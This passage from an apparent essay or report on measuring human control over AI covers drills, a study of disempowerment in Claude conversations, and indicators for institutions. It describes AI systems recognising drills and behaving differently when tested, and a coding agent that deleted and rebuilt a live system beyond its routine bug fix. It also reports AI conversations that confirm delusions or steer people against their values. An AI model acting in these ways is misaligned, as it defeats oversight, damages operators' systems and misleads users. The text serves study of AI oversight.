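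An AI may also recognise a drill and behave differently during it. Suppose an AI obeys requests for B only when it recognises them as drills, and it recognises each drill with probability 0.9. Its chance of passing all 20 drills that ask for B is 12%, rising to 82% if it recognises each with probability 0.99. The best protection is to make drills look exactly like sincere requests and let their outcomes take effect. An AI that wants to pass then has to obey sincere requests too, at least until a decision matters more to it than passing.

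Even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone may behave differently after a test, because the circumstances are different. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent, given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. They argue that such cases fall into a gap between laboratory evaluations and what happens inside the organisations that use AI.

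A council can also practise working without the AI by writing one budget itself every few years. A successful practice year shows that the council could still return to working without the AI at that time. The practice also helps to preserve the skills it tests, provided that the council starts before its competence reaches 0.

### Disempowerment in conversations with an AI

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, analyses 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI, from one week in December 2025. They describe it as the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real use of AI assistants. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values.

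A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a test set.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, although each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

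The study also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, about 720 in the sample, someone appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, about 270, people appeared to have acted against their values, such as by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following an AI's advice never return to say so.

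Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. The cause is unclear. For example, people may complain less about simple mistakes as models make fewer of them, which would make other kinds of conversation a larger share of the sample. Users also rated conversations with this potential more positively than average, so their approval is poor evidence that they are in control.

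The study assesses each conversation separately, so its main rates are closest to trace properties. The trend compares samples of different people at different times and doesn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. Neither measures counterfactual dependence, which would require knowing what each person would have believed or done without the AI. The nearest evidence is remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", in which people guess what they would have done.

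One experiment in the paper does compare alternatives. The researchers generated up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts and picked among them with a *preference model*, which scores answers and is used to train AI assistants. Picking higher-scoring answers left the rate of disempowering answers roughly unchanged. However, the experiment varies the AI's answers, so it doesn't measure influence, which concerns what happens when the *person* chooses differently.

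The definition also leaves out some losses that matter for lock-in. It doesn't count a lost skill as disempowering unless people need it to understand the world or act on their values. For example, someone who has GPS isn't disempowered by losing the ability to navigate by the stars. A council at c = 0 with the Follower AI might not count as disempowered either, even though it can never write a budget again.

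### Indicators for institutions

Methods for measuring human influence over institutions are at an earlier stage. Bollinger and colleagues, drawing on 14 expert interviews, suggest looking for institutional drift in procurement records, budget allocations and regulatory filings. They rate this as highly feasible but of only medium value for detection. They also argue that monitors should watch how people respond to AI, because operators review its work less carefully as it proves useful and gradually hand over decisions without meaning to. Nobody has yet validated these methods on a confirmed loss of control.

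| Measurement | What it records | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP or of major corporate decisions | A level at one time | State |
| Procurement records, budgets and filings over several years | How an institution's reliance on AI has changed | Trace |
| How often officials override an AI's recommendations | A pattern over a period | Trace |
| Rates in *Who's in Charge?* | Signs of distortion within each conversation | Trace |
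| Randomised drills | The difference that instructions make on average | Dependence |

A low override rate is especially hard to interpret. Officials might rarely override an AI because its recommendations are good, or because they have stopped reading them. An institution could find out by planting a few bad recommendations at random and checking whether officials reject them and whether the rejections take effect.
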